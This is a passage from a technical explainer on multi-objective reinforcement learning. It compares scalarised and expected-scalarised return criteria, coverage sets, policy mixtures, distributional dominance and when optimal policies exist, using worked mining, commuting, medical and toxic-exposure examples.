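| Plan | Total in each run | SER | ESR | RSR | Equal weights, any criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin and spend both steps at the chosen single-mineral site | (20, 0) or (0, 20) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
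| Spend one step at each single-mineral site | (10, 9) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Spend both steps at the mixed site | (8, 8) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Each criterion selects a different plan when utility is the smaller tonnage, but all of them select the coin toss when utility weights the two tonnages equally. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar two-step example using Nash social welfare. In that example, the best policy under SER is a coin toss between two extreme actions, while the best policy under ESR is a compromise that no weighted sum selects.

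### Scoring each step separately

RSR is the easiest criterion to work with, because u(rₜ) is an ordinary reward and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. But, as the two-step examples show, it can give the wrong answer if the user cares about totals. Roijers and colleagues give another case, using the augmented Tchebycheff function. The ideal result is (3, 3), both weights are 0.5, ε is 0.01 and there is no discounting. An agent receives (0, 3) in one step and (3, 0) in another. Its total is exactly the ideal, so the utility of the total is 0. But each step is 3 short on one objective, a weighted distance of 1.5, and so scores

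−1.5 − 0.01 × 1.5 = −1.515.

The two steps together score −3.03. Part of the discrepancy arises because the function compares each step with an ideal meant for the whole run. Halving the ideal to (1.5, 1.5) for each step still leaves a discrepancy, since the two scores then add up to −1.53.

The utility of a total is therefore not the sum of the utilities of its parts. This matters because most standard training methods rely on the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

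*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) describes a more everyday case. A cook has a limited time to catch fish at a river and gather wood in a forest, and needs two pieces of wood to grill each fish. Utility is the number of fish the cook can grill. Fish without wood and wood without fish are both worth 0, so an agent that scored each step separately would get no reward for collecting either.

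*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper on aligning AI with people whose values differ, overgeneralizes from such problems when it concludes that a non-linear function can apply only to accumulated returns, never to the reward of a single step. Mertens and colleagues argue that RSR is appropriate when the rewards of a single step matter in their own right, for instance when some combination of them is dangerous. Suppose a mine can safely blast rock or have a crew in the tunnel, but not both at once. The week's totals show how much blasting and tunnel work took place, but not whether they happened at the same time.

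### Which criterion gives the higher score

If every run of a policy ends at the same return vector, as with C, SER and ESR agree. If the runs differ, the shape of the utility function determines which score is higher. For a concave function, Jensen's inequality gives

E[u(G)] ≤ u(E[G]),

so ESR is never higher than SER. The smaller tonnage is concave, which is why the coin toss lost value when the company looked at single runs. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, point out that a policy can be optimal under SER and still score 0 under ESR, if it collects plenty of one objective or the other but never both in the same run. A good score under SER thus guarantees nothing about single runs.

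For a convex function, the inequality is reversed. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, work through an example with the utility function V₁² + V₂², which is monotone as long as neither objective is negative. The user chooses between two lotteries:

| Lottery | Possible results | Average | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 3) or (2, 3), equally likely | (3, 3) | 18 | 19 |
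| Second | (1, 3) with 90% probability, (10, 2) with 10% | (1.9, 2.9) | 12.02 | 19.4 |

The first lottery is better under SER and the second is better under ESR. For this function, each lottery's ESR score exceeds its SER score by the sum of the variances of the two objectives, which is 1 for the first lottery and 7.38 for the second. This user gains from variation between runs, and SER does not count that gain.

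Threshold functions are neither concave nor convex, so the utility of the average outcome can be higher or lower than the average utility of the runs. Suppose utility is the number of minerals that reach a required amount, and the company tosses a coin between A and B. Each run then delivers ten tonnes of one mineral and none of the other, and scores 1. If the requirement is four tonnes, the average outcome, (5, 5), meets it for both minerals and scores 2. If the requirement is six tonnes, the same average scores 0.

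### Between one run and infinitely many

SER describes a user who averages over a very large number of runs, and ESR describes one who judges every run separately. Many users are somewhere in between. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) studies users who average over K independent runs, with a cost that depends on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. If the cost is linear, K makes no difference. If it is convex, the expected cost with finitely many runs is at least as high as with infinitely many. For strongly convex costs, the paper proves a lower bound on this gap that grows with the variation between runs and shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

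Making each run longer does not necessarily close the gap. Santos and colleagues give a counterexample to earlier work suggesting that the gap would disappear if runs were infinitely long. In their example, the agent's first action leads it into one of two states that it can never leave, so a run of any length shows only one of the two outcomes. The coin toss between A and B has the same structure.

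The mining company can calculate how many runs it needs. Suppose it tosses a new coin before each run, pools the output of K runs and takes the smaller of the two average tonnages. The expected utility is:

| Runs pooled (K) | 1 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between A and B | 0 | 2.5 | 3.77 | 4.02 | 4.60 | 5 |
| Policy C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The coin toss first beats C at 16 runs. A company that plans ten runs should therefore choose C, even though it pools its output and SER recommends the coin toss. If it can coordinate its runs, it can do better than either by alternating A and B, which gives an average of exactly (5, 5) for every pair.

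### Choosing a criterion

Medical treatment is the standard example of when to use ESR. Suppose two treatments are each rated from 0 to 10 for recovery and for freedom from side effects. The first gives (10, 0) to half of the patients and (0, 10) to the other half, while the second gives (4, 4) to everyone. The first has the better average, (5, 5), but a patient who wants a tolerable result on both counts should choose the second, because every patient given the first scores 0 on one of them.

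The choice is less clear for a daily commute, which the commuter repeats hundreds of times. Hayes and colleagues recommend SER if the employer is flexible, because early days can make up for late ones, and ESR if the employer fines the commuter for every late arrival. Suppose the train always takes 30 minutes, while driving takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 60 minutes on the fifth. Driving suits a commuter with a flexible employer because it averages only 28 minutes. The train suits a commuter who leaves home 40 minutes before a strict employer's starting time, because it is never late, while driving would make the commuter late one day in five.

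Repetition alone, then, does not justify SER. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé make the same point about comfort, since a commute that is quick and pleasant on some days and miserable on others may be worse than a steady commute with the same average. But they treat a mining company as a case for SER, arguing that it supplies customers from its average output. This holds if the company can store minerals between runs, but a company that must deliver after every run is in the same position as the patient.

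The choice also depends on what the designer treats as an objective. Rădulescu and colleagues use SER for the commuter who wants to be on time at least 75% of the time. Average journey time does not measure how often the commuter is late, so the designer has to add an objective that equals 1 on a punctual day and 0 otherwise. Its average is the share of punctual days. Driving gives an average of 0.8, which meets the target.

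The designer must also take care in deciding what counts as a run. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues describe a power plant that must limit its pollution. They recommend SER if the limit covers a whole year, since the plant may then pollute more on some days than on others, and ESR if the city fines the plant for each day above a set level. But an annual limit applies to what the plant actually emits in a year, not to its expected emissions. If the expected total equals the limit, the plant may break the limit in about half of all years. SER is a good approximation when high and low days mostly cancel out. If one cold winter can raise emissions for months, the designer should treat the year as a single run and use ESR.

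ESR also affects which policies a designer must keep when the utility function is unknown, because two policies with the same value vector can have different expected utility. The next section covers this problem.

### Actions that depend on past rewards

Under ESR, the best action in a given state can depend on the reward the agent has already collected. Let R be its total so far and F the reward still to come. The agent should maximise E[u(R + F)], which may require different actions from maximising E[u(F)] when u is non-linear.

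Roijers and colleagues give an example in which utility is the smaller of two totals. An agent can reach the same state with totals of either (5, 0) or (3, 3). It then takes one last action, with a reward of either (4, 4) or (0, 5).

| Total so far | After taking (4, 4) | After taking (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | (9, 4), utility 4 | (5, 5), utility 5 |
| (3, 3) | (7, 7), utility 7 | (3, 8), utility 3 |

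The agent should take (0, 5) in the first case and (4, 4) in the second. If both histories are equally likely, this gives an average utility of 6. An agent that sees only the current state can average at most 5.5, by always taking (4, 4).

The loss from ignoring the past can be much greater. Peng and colleagues consider an agent that wants to maximise the product of two objectives and must choose between future rewards of (1, 1) and (10, 0). If only future rewards count, (1, 1) is better, since its product is 1 and the other's is 0. But if the agent has already collected (0, 10), then (10, 0) is better, since it brings the total to (10, 10), with a product of 100, while (1, 1) brings it to (1, 11), with a product of 11.

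The best action also depends on the time remaining. Suppose the cook in the fishing task is at the river with five steps left. If the cook has already caught two fish, the cook should spend one step walking to the forest and four gathering wood. If the cook has caught none, it is better to keep fishing for another step or two. Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé compared learning agents and found that those with access to their past rewards did much better than those without. In a larger, randomly generated task, the final difference was small. They suggest this is because its rewards were scattered so randomly, so the importance of memory depends on the task.

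Under SER, an agent that is allowed to act at random does not need this memory. In the example with two histories, an agent that ignores its history and tosses a coin between (4, 4) and (0, 5) has an average total of (6, 6). This scores 6 under SER, the highest score available, but only 4.75 under ESR.

Under SER, the worth of an action depends on the average result of the whole policy, as Kim and colleagues explain. A little more of the first mineral raises the mining company's utility if its policy averages (4, 6), but adds nothing if the policy averages (6, 4). The agent therefore cannot evaluate an action from the current state and the action's consequences alone, even if it remembers everything that has happened in the run.

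### Toxic exposure on several timescales

All of this assumes that one criterion fits the whole problem. Mertens and colleagues argue that it may not, because a single decision can affect utility on several timescales. Their example, mentioned earlier, is a company whose three workers handle toxic substances. Each day it assigns one worker to each of three tasks. The worker's dose is the toxicity of the task multiplied by one minus the worker's skill, plus some random variation. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the workers have skills of 0.75, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives these average daily doses before the random variation:

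| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| Worker 2 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 3 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

Each worker's utility follows an S-shaped curve that is close to 1 at low doses, one half at a threshold and close to 0 well above it. The threshold is 25 for a single day and 400 for a 30-day month. The company's utility is the sum of the three workers' utilities.

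Mertens and colleagues trained agents under each criterion, using a different learning algorithm for each and three random seeds. RSR applied the daily curve to each day's doses. ESR applied the monthly curve to each month's total, and SER applied it to the average monthly total. A fourth agent maximised the product of all three utilities, using an evolutionary search. The schedules were quite different:

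- **RSR:** The workers mostly stayed on the tasks that matched their skill, with little switching.
- **ESR:** The workers switched tasks so that everyone's monthly dose was around 400, although some daily doses exceeded 25.
- **SER:** Workers 1 and 2 rotated and stayed below 400, while the least skilled, worker 3, was "sacrificed" to the more toxic work.
- **Combined:** The workers switched, but worker 3 did the most toxic task even more often than under SER.

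Mertens and colleagues conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection, which it might miss if it looked at only one timescale. They suspect that such problems are common. In radiation therapy, for example, doctors must limit the damage from each session while making the total dose high enough to kill the tumour. A company may want to keep the average waiting time low and avoid the few very long waits that lead to bad reviews. There can be intermediate timescales. Toxicologists also study exposure over about 90 days, which would be three runs of the monthly schedule, or K = 3 in the terms of Santos and colleagues.

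The argument for several timescales is convincing, but the experiment is weak evidence about which schedule is best under each criterion. Mertens and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, and it covers only one simplified problem. Each criterion also had its own algorithm, so the schedules may differ partly because some algorithms learned better than others.

A calculation without the random variation suggests that the ESR agent's even schedule was probably not the best one under ESR. No schedule can keep all three workers at or below 400. The most even one gives each of them about 406 a month and has a utility of 1.40. If worker 3 always does task 1, worker 1 does task 2 and worker 2 does task 3, the utility is 1.98. Without random variation, SER and ESR give a fixed schedule the same score, so the second schedule is better under both, at worker 3's expense. The variation in the study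 is too small to reverse such a large difference.

The study also describes the workers as safe under RSR and ESR. But the RSR schedule favours keeping worker 1 on task 1, which exceeds the monthly threshold, though not the daily one.

The sacrifice has more to do with how the company adds up its workers' utilities than with the timescale. Once worker 3 is far above the threshold, further exposure hardly lowers the total, while keeping the other two safe raises it. Kim and colleagues describe this problem in general terms: if a designer adds up several expected utilities, the agent may neglect the lowest ones. Their remedy uses two functions,

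u₂(E[u₁(G)]),

where u₁ turns the return vector of each run into a list of utilities, and u₂ combines the averages of those utilities into one number. If u₁ leaves the return vector unchanged, this is SER. If u₂ simply adds, it is ESR.

This partly fills the gap that Mertens and colleagues see in the literature, because it combines effects on single runs with effects on averages. A designer could include daily effects by adding them to the reward vector as extra components. However, the method requires u₂ to be concave, and the S-shaped curve for long-run exposure isn't, so the method doesn't cover their combined objective in its current form.

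The designer must also decide whether to protect the worker who is worst off on average or the one who is worst off each month. Let u₁ give each worker's utility for the month, and let u₂ take the minimum of the workers' average utilities. The even schedule then scores 0.47. The company could do better by giving task 1 to a randomly chosen worker each month and keeping the other two on their less toxic tasks. Each worker's average utility is then at least 0.63, even though someone exceeds the threshold every month. If the company instead takes the minimum within each month and then averages, this rotation scores about 0.03, and the even schedule is far better.

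## Choosing which policies to keep for the user

If the designer doesn't know the user's utility function, training has to produce a set of policies from which someone later picks one. The set should contain a best policy for every utility function the user might have, with as few extra policies as possible. The less the designer assumes about utility, the more policies the set may need. The first part of this section applies utility to the value vector, as under SER.

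Roijers and colleagues distinguish two kinds of set. The undominated set contains every policy that is best, or ties for best, under at least one of the utility functions that the designer considers possible. A coverage set is any part of the undominated set that still contains a best policy for each of those functions. A problem has one undominated set but may have several coverage sets, because the designer can drop policies that only ever tie for best. These sets have different names under the two assumptions:

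| Assumption about utility | Undominated set | Coverage set |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with unknown weights | Convex hull | Convex coverage set |
| Monotone | Pareto front | Pareto coverage set |

In the mining task, the convex hull contains A and B, while the Pareto front also contains C. If the company finds a fourth site, D, that yields (5, 5), D dominates C and the Pareto front becomes A, B and D. D also belongs to the convex hull, because it ties with A and B when the weights are equal. But A and B alone are a convex coverage set, because at least one of them is optimal for any given weights. A Pareto coverage set must still contain A, B and D, because a policy on the front is redundant only if another has the same value vector.

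### Straight lines and dents

Plotting the policies on a graph shows why the two assumptions lead to different sets. Each policy is a point, with the first objective on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. For weights of 0.6 and 0.4, all points with the same utility lie on a straight line that falls by 1.5 units for every unit to the right. Lines further up and to the right have higher utility, so the best policy is the last point the line touches as it moves in that direction. Other weights change the line's slope, but no straight line can touch a point last if that point lies below the segment joining two others. C lies below the segment joining A and B, which is why it is never the best policy under any weights.

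Lines drawn straight up and straight to the right from C mark the region where another policy would dominate it. If no other policy lies in this region or on its edges, C is on the Pareto front. C can pass this test even if it lies in a concave part of the front, where no linear utility function would select it.

In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued that the common practice of combining objectives into one number is fundamentally limited as a way to find Pareto fronts. They recommended designing systems that approximate the whole front, and presented three benchmark problems with known fronts so researchers can check what an algorithm misses.

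In practice, the limit shows up as sudden jumps. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) gives an example with two states and two actions, a and b. In state 1, a yields a reward of (1, 5) and b yields (5, 1). In state 2, a yields (10, 1) and b yields (5, 2). Whatever the agent does, it is equally likely to be in either state at the next step. The discount factor γ is 0.5.

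A run that starts in state 1 first collects that state's reward once. The later discount factors add up to 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, and each state accounts for half of this on average. The value vector is therefore 1.5 times the reward in state 1 plus 0.5 times the reward in state 2. Let w be the weight on the first objective.

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value vector | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
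| a | b | (4, 8.5) | w is below 1/6 |
| a | a | (6.5, 8) | w is between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| b | a | (12.5, 2) | w is above 1/2 |
| b | b | (10, 2.5) | never |

The value of the second objective drops from 8 at w = 0.49 to 2 at w = 0.51. The last policy lies in a concave region of the Pareto front, although none of the other three policies dominates it.

Roijers and colleagues warn that the set can also depend on where runs begin. When runs begin in state 2, always taking a yields (15.5, 4) and always taking b yields (10, 3.5). The first now dominates the second, so the designer can discard the policy in the last row.

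### Deterministic policies with memory

A designer who rules out randomness must also consider policies that use the time or the agent's history. White's example, introduced earlier, has one state and three actions that yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the agent alternates between the first two actions, starting with the first, its value vector is

V₁ = 3 + 3γ² + 3γ⁴ + … = 3 / (1 − γ²)

V₂ = 3γ + 3γ³ + 3γ⁵ + … = 3γ / (1 − γ²).

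At γ = 0.9, this gives the earlier result of about (15.8, 14.2). Repeating the third action yields 1 / (1 − γ) on each objective, so alternating is better on both objectives whenever V₂, the smaller of its two values, exceeds 1 / (1 − γ). This simplifies to 3γ > 1 + γ, or γ > 0.5.

Other schedules of the first two actions divide the total of 30 differently. For example, the agent can collect 15 on each objective by taking the first action whenever its discounted reward does not exceed what remains of the 15, and the second action otherwise. It then takes the first action for six steps, the second for five, the first once more, and so on. The same rule works for any other division of the total as long as γ is at least 0.5.

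The Pareto front of deterministic policies is therefore infinite, even though the problem has only one state. A Pareto coverage set needs a separate schedule for every possible division, whereas a convex coverage set needs only two policies, "always take the first action" and "always take the second".

### Mixing a few policies

If the agent can choose between those two policies at random, they are also enough for a user with a monotone utility function. The mixture policy that follows the first with probability p and the second otherwise has the value vector (30p, 30(1 − p)), so varying p gives every division of the total of 30 between the two objectives.

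Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2009) examined the advantages of stochastic mixtures of policies in *Constructing stochastic mixture policies for episodic multiobjective reinforcement learning tasks*. Roijers and colleagues build on this work to show that mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set always form a Pareto coverage set. They prove this by contradiction. If some policy lay beyond the surface these mixtures form, it would have a higher weighted sum than every policy in the convex coverage set for some choice of weights. But by definition, the set already contains a best policy for those weights.

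In the two-state example, a mixture that chooses the policy worth (6.5, 8) with probability 5/12 and the policy worth (12.5, 2) with probability 7/12 averages (10, 4.5). This dominates (10, 2.5), the policy in the dent. The designer should mix only neighbouring policies on the outer edge. An equal mixture of (4, 8.5) and (12.5, 2), which are not neighbours, averages (8.25, 5.25), but a mixture of the neighbours (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) can reach (8.25, 6.25).

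The agent can get (10, 4.5) without drawing a policy at the start of each run, by following a stationary policy that always takes a in state 2 and takes b with probability 7/12 in state 1. In general, the action probabilities at each step differ from the probabilities of the mixture, because actions affect how often the agent returns to a state.

According to Lu and colleagues, researchers believed for more than a decade that the value vectors of stationary policies form an irregular shape, and blamed this for the failures of weighted sums. Lu and colleagues prove that the shape is convex if stationary policies may be random. Li and Czarnecki (2019), in *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning*, credit Chatterjee and colleagues (2006) with an earlier proof that random stationary policies suffice for Pareto optimality if all objectives share a discount factor.

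Under SER, then, the designer needs a full Pareto coverage set only if the utility function is unknown, it may be non-linear, and the policy must be deterministic. The table below, adapted from Roijers and colleagues, covers the other cases.

| Utility function | Randomness | If the function is known | If the function is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Allowed or not | One deterministic stationary policy | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |
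| Monotone | Not allowed | One deterministic policy, possibly with memory | Pareto coverage set of deterministic policies, including those with memory |
| Monotone | Allowed | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies, which the agent can mix |

Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024) point out in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective* that some papers use the terms for the two coverage sets interchangeably, although the methods in those papers can find only a convex coverage set. Such a method is enough for a user who accepts mixtures of policies, but not for one who needs a deterministic policy that compromises between objectives.

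### Why weights cannot single out a mixture

Because mixtures lie on the outer edge, each one ties for best at some weights, but no weights make it the only best policy. In the two-state example, the mixture (10, 4.5) has the highest utility at w = 0.5, which is 7.25, but so do the deterministic policies (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) and every other mixture of the two. A learning algorithm may return any of them at that weight, and even the slightest change in w makes one of the two deterministic policies the only best one.

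Lu and colleagues address this by adding a bonus to every component of the reward, equal to a multiple of the entropy of the agent's choice, a measure of how random it is. This bends the flat edge outwards, so that each weight has its own best point. With a bonus of 0.2 times the entropy, weights of 0.49, 0.5 and 0.51 give about (8.9, 5.6), (9.5, 5) and (10.1, 4.4), not counting the bonus. But too large a bonus pulls the agent away from what the user wants. In their tests on a simulated hopping robot, the largest bonus worsened final performance.

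Alternatively, the designer can find the deterministic policies first and then set the mixing probabilities directly. With two objectives, this only requires joining neighbouring points with straight lines. With three, the points are the corners of flat faces, and the designer has to work out which corners share a face.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) give a method for this in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, which applies when the designer knows the whole MOMDP and runs can start in any state. They prove that, barring numerical coincidences, the policies at neighbouring corners differ in their action in only one state. In the two-state example, changing the action in state 2 leads from (4, 8.5) to (6.5, 8), and then changing the action in state 1 leads to (12.5, 2).

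The algorithm finds one corner by solving an ordinary MDP with arbitrary positive weights. It then evaluates the policies that differ from that corner's policy in a single state, works out which faces meet at the corner, and moves on to the other corners of those faces. With five states and five actions, each corner has only 20 such policies to check, out of 3,125 deterministic stationary policies. The algorithm needs one round per corner, so a front with many corners still takes a long time.

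### Users who reject random choices

Roijers and colleagues note that choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be inappropriate, and Hayes and colleagues expect patients to object. In other settings, random choice is harmless or even useful. Deschamps and colleagues suggest that a fleet of self-driving cars should choose its routes partly at random so that the cars don't all take the same road.

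A designer should find out why a user objects to policies that choose at random. A doctor, for example, may be unable to justify choosing a patient's treatment at random, however good the average results are. In that case, the designer has to use deterministic policies and, if utility may be non-linear, keep a Pareto coverage set of them.

Other users object only to the uneven results. Deschamps and colleagues describe a delivery company with two large clients. A mixture that serves only one client per run treats them equally on average, but in each run the other client gets no deliveries and may end the contract. The company would accept a truck that picked the next client at random at every stop, if each run were long enough for deliveries to even out. Its utility depends on the results of each single run, so the designer should use ESR.

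### Comparing whole distributions

Under ESR, as shown earlier, a mixture can never score above the best of its parts. Keeping only the Pareto front is also no longer safe. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Röpke, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a choice between two treatments, where the patient's utility is the product of the two objectives. The first treatment yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and the second always yields (0.45, 0.45). A designer who keeps only the Pareto front discards the second because the first has a better average, (0.5, 0.5). But the second has an expected utility of 0.2025, while the first has an expected utility of 0.

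The designer therefore has to compare the probabilities of all possible results. With one objective, a standard tool is first-order stochastic dominance. One policy dominates another if, for every level of return, it is no more likely than the other to end at or below that level. Every user with a monotone utility function is then at least as well off with the dominant policy.

To extend this to several objectives, let F(v) be the probability that a run ends at or below v on every objective at once. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues say that one policy ESR-dominates another if its F(v) is never higher and is lower for at least one v. The policies that no other policy ESR-dominates form the ESR set. For the mining company, two values of v are enough to compare policy C with a coin toss between A and B:

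| v | F(v) for the coin toss | F(v) for C |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 10) | 0.5 | 0 |

Each policy has the lower probability in one case, so neither dominates the other and the designer keeps both. C does dominate a policy that yields (4, 4) or (3, 3) with equal probability.

However, this test is not safe for every monotone utility function. Of the two gambles from the test of additive independence, the first yields (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and the second yields (0, 0) or (10, 10) with equal probability. F is never higher for the first gamble than for the second, and at v = (0, 0) it is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the first gamble ESR-dominates the second. But an alloy maker, whose utility is the smaller of the two tonnages, gets an expected utility of 0 from the first gamble and 5 from the second.

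Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues describe ESR dominance as valid for all monotone utility functions, but their proof also requires that

∂²u / ∂V₁∂V₂ ≤ 0.

An extra unit of one objective must not become more valuable when the user has more of the other. This condition holds for a user who mainly fears ending up with little of everything, but not for one who needs both objectives together.

Röpke and colleagues use a stricter test for discarding a policy, called distributional dominance. The better policy must also have a strictly better distribution on at least one objective taken alone. The two gambles have the same distribution on each objective, so neither dominates the other. The policies that no other policy dominates in this sense form the distributional undominated set. This set always contains the Pareto front, because if one policy distributionally dominates another, its averages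 also dominate the other's.

This helps the alloy maker only a little. If the first gamble yields (11, 0) or (0, 11) instead, it distributionally dominates the second, but the alloy maker still gets nothing from it. Röpke and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to users who meet the condition on the second derivative, whom they call multivariate risk-averse. The patient in their example does not meet it, because the second derivative of V₁ × V₂ is 1. The set does keep the right treatment for this patient, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

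A stricter test is safe for every monotone function. The designer discards a policy only if its possible results can be paired, probability for probability, with results of another policy that are at least as high on every objective. Neither result of the gamble between (11, 0) and (0, 11) is at least as high as (10, 10) on both objectives, so the designer keeps both gambles. The drawback of this test is that it leaves a larger set of policies.

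Röpke and colleagues also define a smaller set of policies, the convex distributional undominated set, for the users their guarantee covers. Suppose a designer can choose among A, B and a policy E that yields (10, 0) or (0, 9) with equal probability. Neither A nor B alone dominates E, but an equal mixture of them does. A user's expected utility from the mixture is halfway between their expected utilities from A and B, so at least one of the two must be better than E for that user. The designer can therefore discard E even if the agent can't mix policies. The smaller set contains the policies that remain after all such comparisons.

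### Keeping the choice manageable

Sets based on distributions can be far larger than those based on averages. Röpke and colleagues computed them for randomly generated two-objective problems, five of each size.

| Problem size | Policies in the distributional undominated set | Also in the convex version | Also in the Pareto front | Also in the convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 states, 2 actions, 3 steps | 13 | 96% | 40% | 36% |
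| 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps | 372 | 61% | 6% | 3% |
| 15 states, 4 actions, 7 steps | 639 | 53% | 3% | 1% |

The largest problems took 17 hours each on average, even though the algorithm rounded the distributions and merged similar ones when a set grew too large. A designer who can justify SER, or a weighted sum, therefore greatly reduces both the computation and the user's work.

If the Pareto front is too large, the designer can approximate it. Roijers and colleagues describe keeping a smaller set of policies, chosen so that for every possible policy, some policy in the set falls short of it by at most ε on each objective. In White's example with γ = 0.9, ten schedules cover the infinite front with ε = 1.5. A user whose utility is a weighted sum loses at most 1.5 in utility, because the weights add up to 1. But a user who needs at least 15 on the first objective may get only 13.5 from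 the nearest schedule, so the designer should ask about thresholds before choosing ε.

Partial knowledge of the user's preferences can shrink the set without this risk. In the two-state example, if the designer knows that utility is a weighted sum with w between 0.2 and 0.45, they need to keep only the policy with (6.5, 8). For non-linear utility functions, Lorenz dominance and limits on exchange rates between objectives can also shrink the set without this risk.

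Once the set is ready, a computer can select the policy with the highest utility if the user's utility function has become known. Otherwise, Hayes and colleagues suggest showing the user all the value vectors if there are few, and using a method such as Zintgraf and colleagues' preference questions if there are many. When mixtures are allowed, the designer can show the corners first and then let the user move between neighbouring corners by changing the mixing probability.

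Under ESR, a list of value vectors doesn't give the user enough information to choose a policy. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues give the example of a town that relies on solar power and must choose between building a gas plant and adding batteries. The town wants low emissions and a reliable supply, and it will build only once, so it needs to see how likely each option is to leave it short of power and what the emissions would be in each case.

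## Checking that a best policy exists and that a utility function can express the preferences

The previous sections assumed that some policy has the highest utility and that some utility function describes what the user wants. Rodriguez-Soto shows that both assumptions can fail, even in very small problems. A designer therefore has to check them when assuming only monotonicity, but not when assuming a weighted sum, because a weighted sum always has a best policy.

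### A utility function that no policy maximises

Suppose the mining company operates for one step and digs up one tonne of either mineral. If the agent chooses the first mineral with probability p, its value vector is (p, 1 − p). A tonne of the first mineral is worth 0.5 and a tonne of the second is worth 1. The company also holds a licence worth 1, which it keeps only if its average output of the first mineral is above zero. Under SER, its utility is

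u(V) = V₁/2 + V₂, plus 1 if V₁ > 0.

This function is strictly monotone. It is Rodriguez-Soto's function with a mining scenario added. For any p above zero, its value is p/2 + (1 − p) + 1 = 2 − p/2.

| p | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.95 | 1.995 | 1 |

Halving p always raises utility, but setting it to zero loses the licence. The company can get its utility as close to 2 as it likes but can never reach 2, so no policy is best. Using memory doesn't help, because every policy in this problem has a value vector of the form (p, 1 − p). All of these policies lie on the Pareto front, so a designer could compute the whole front and still have no best policy to offer the company.

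An earlier paper, *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, 2024), uses the same two actions with a utility of 1/|V₁ − V₂|, or 0 if the two values are equal. This utility grows without limit as p approaches one half, but is 0 at one half. Unlike the newer example, it is strictly monotone only among the policies on this front, since it ranks (2, 0) below (1, 0).

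In practice, the company loses little by settling for p = 0.01, where the utility is within 0.005 of its limit. But a learning algorithm may keep lowering p, and a small error near zero halves the utility. The designer should ask what the licence requires. If it requires an average of at least 0.01 tonnes, then p = 0.01 is the best policy.

### Why continuity is enough

Rodriguez-Soto proves that under SER, for problems with finitely many states and actions, every continuous utility function has a best policy from any start state. The proof relies on the shape formed by the value vectors of all policies, including random ones. This shape has finitely many corners, each belonging to a deterministic stationary policy, and every other point is an average of corners. The shape is therefore compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its own edges.

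There is a sequence of policies whose utility approaches the highest possible level. Because the shape is bounded, some of their value vectors must close in on a single point. The shape includes its edges, so that point is the value vector of some policy. Utility is continuous, so that policy reaches the highest level. In the licence example, the value vectors close in on (0, 1), which is available, but utility is not continuous there and drops from almost 2 to 1.

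The best policy can also be stationary, although it may have to be stochastic. For any policy and any one start state, some stationary policy has the same value vector.

Of the five families of non-linear functions described earlier, the minimum, the augmented Tchebycheff function, Nash social welfare and the generalised Gini index are continuous. The threshold function is not, but it has only finitely many possible scores, so some policy must reach the highest one available. Other functions with jumps also have a best policy if they take the higher value at the threshold itself. For example, a best policy exists if the bonus is for "at least four tonnes", but might not if it is for "more than four tonnes".

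### Postponing an action forever

Under ESR, a utility function can lack a best policy because the agent can always do better by delaying a necessary action. In Rodriguez-Soto's example, the agent chooses forever between rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1000), with γ = 0.1. If both discounted totals are positive, utility is their sum. Otherwise it is −1 divided by their sum, which is slightly below zero. The agent must therefore take (1, 0) at least once, but each time it gives up 1,000 units of the other objective, and discounting makes that loss smaller the longer the agent waits.

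If the agent takes (1, 0) exactly once, after k steps of (0, 1000), its utility is about

1111.1 − 999 × 0.1ᵏ.

This gives 112.1 for k = 0, 1011.2 for k = 1 and 1101.1 for k = 2. Waiting one more step always increases utility, but waiting forever leaves the first total at zero and makes utility negative.

Only the deterministic stationary policies have negative utility in this example, although Rodriguez-Soto dismisses all stationary policies for that reason. An agent that picks (1, 0) with 1% probability at every step is certain to collect both rewards eventually, and has an expected utility of about 1,100. Lowering the probability raises the expected utility further, so there is still no best policy.

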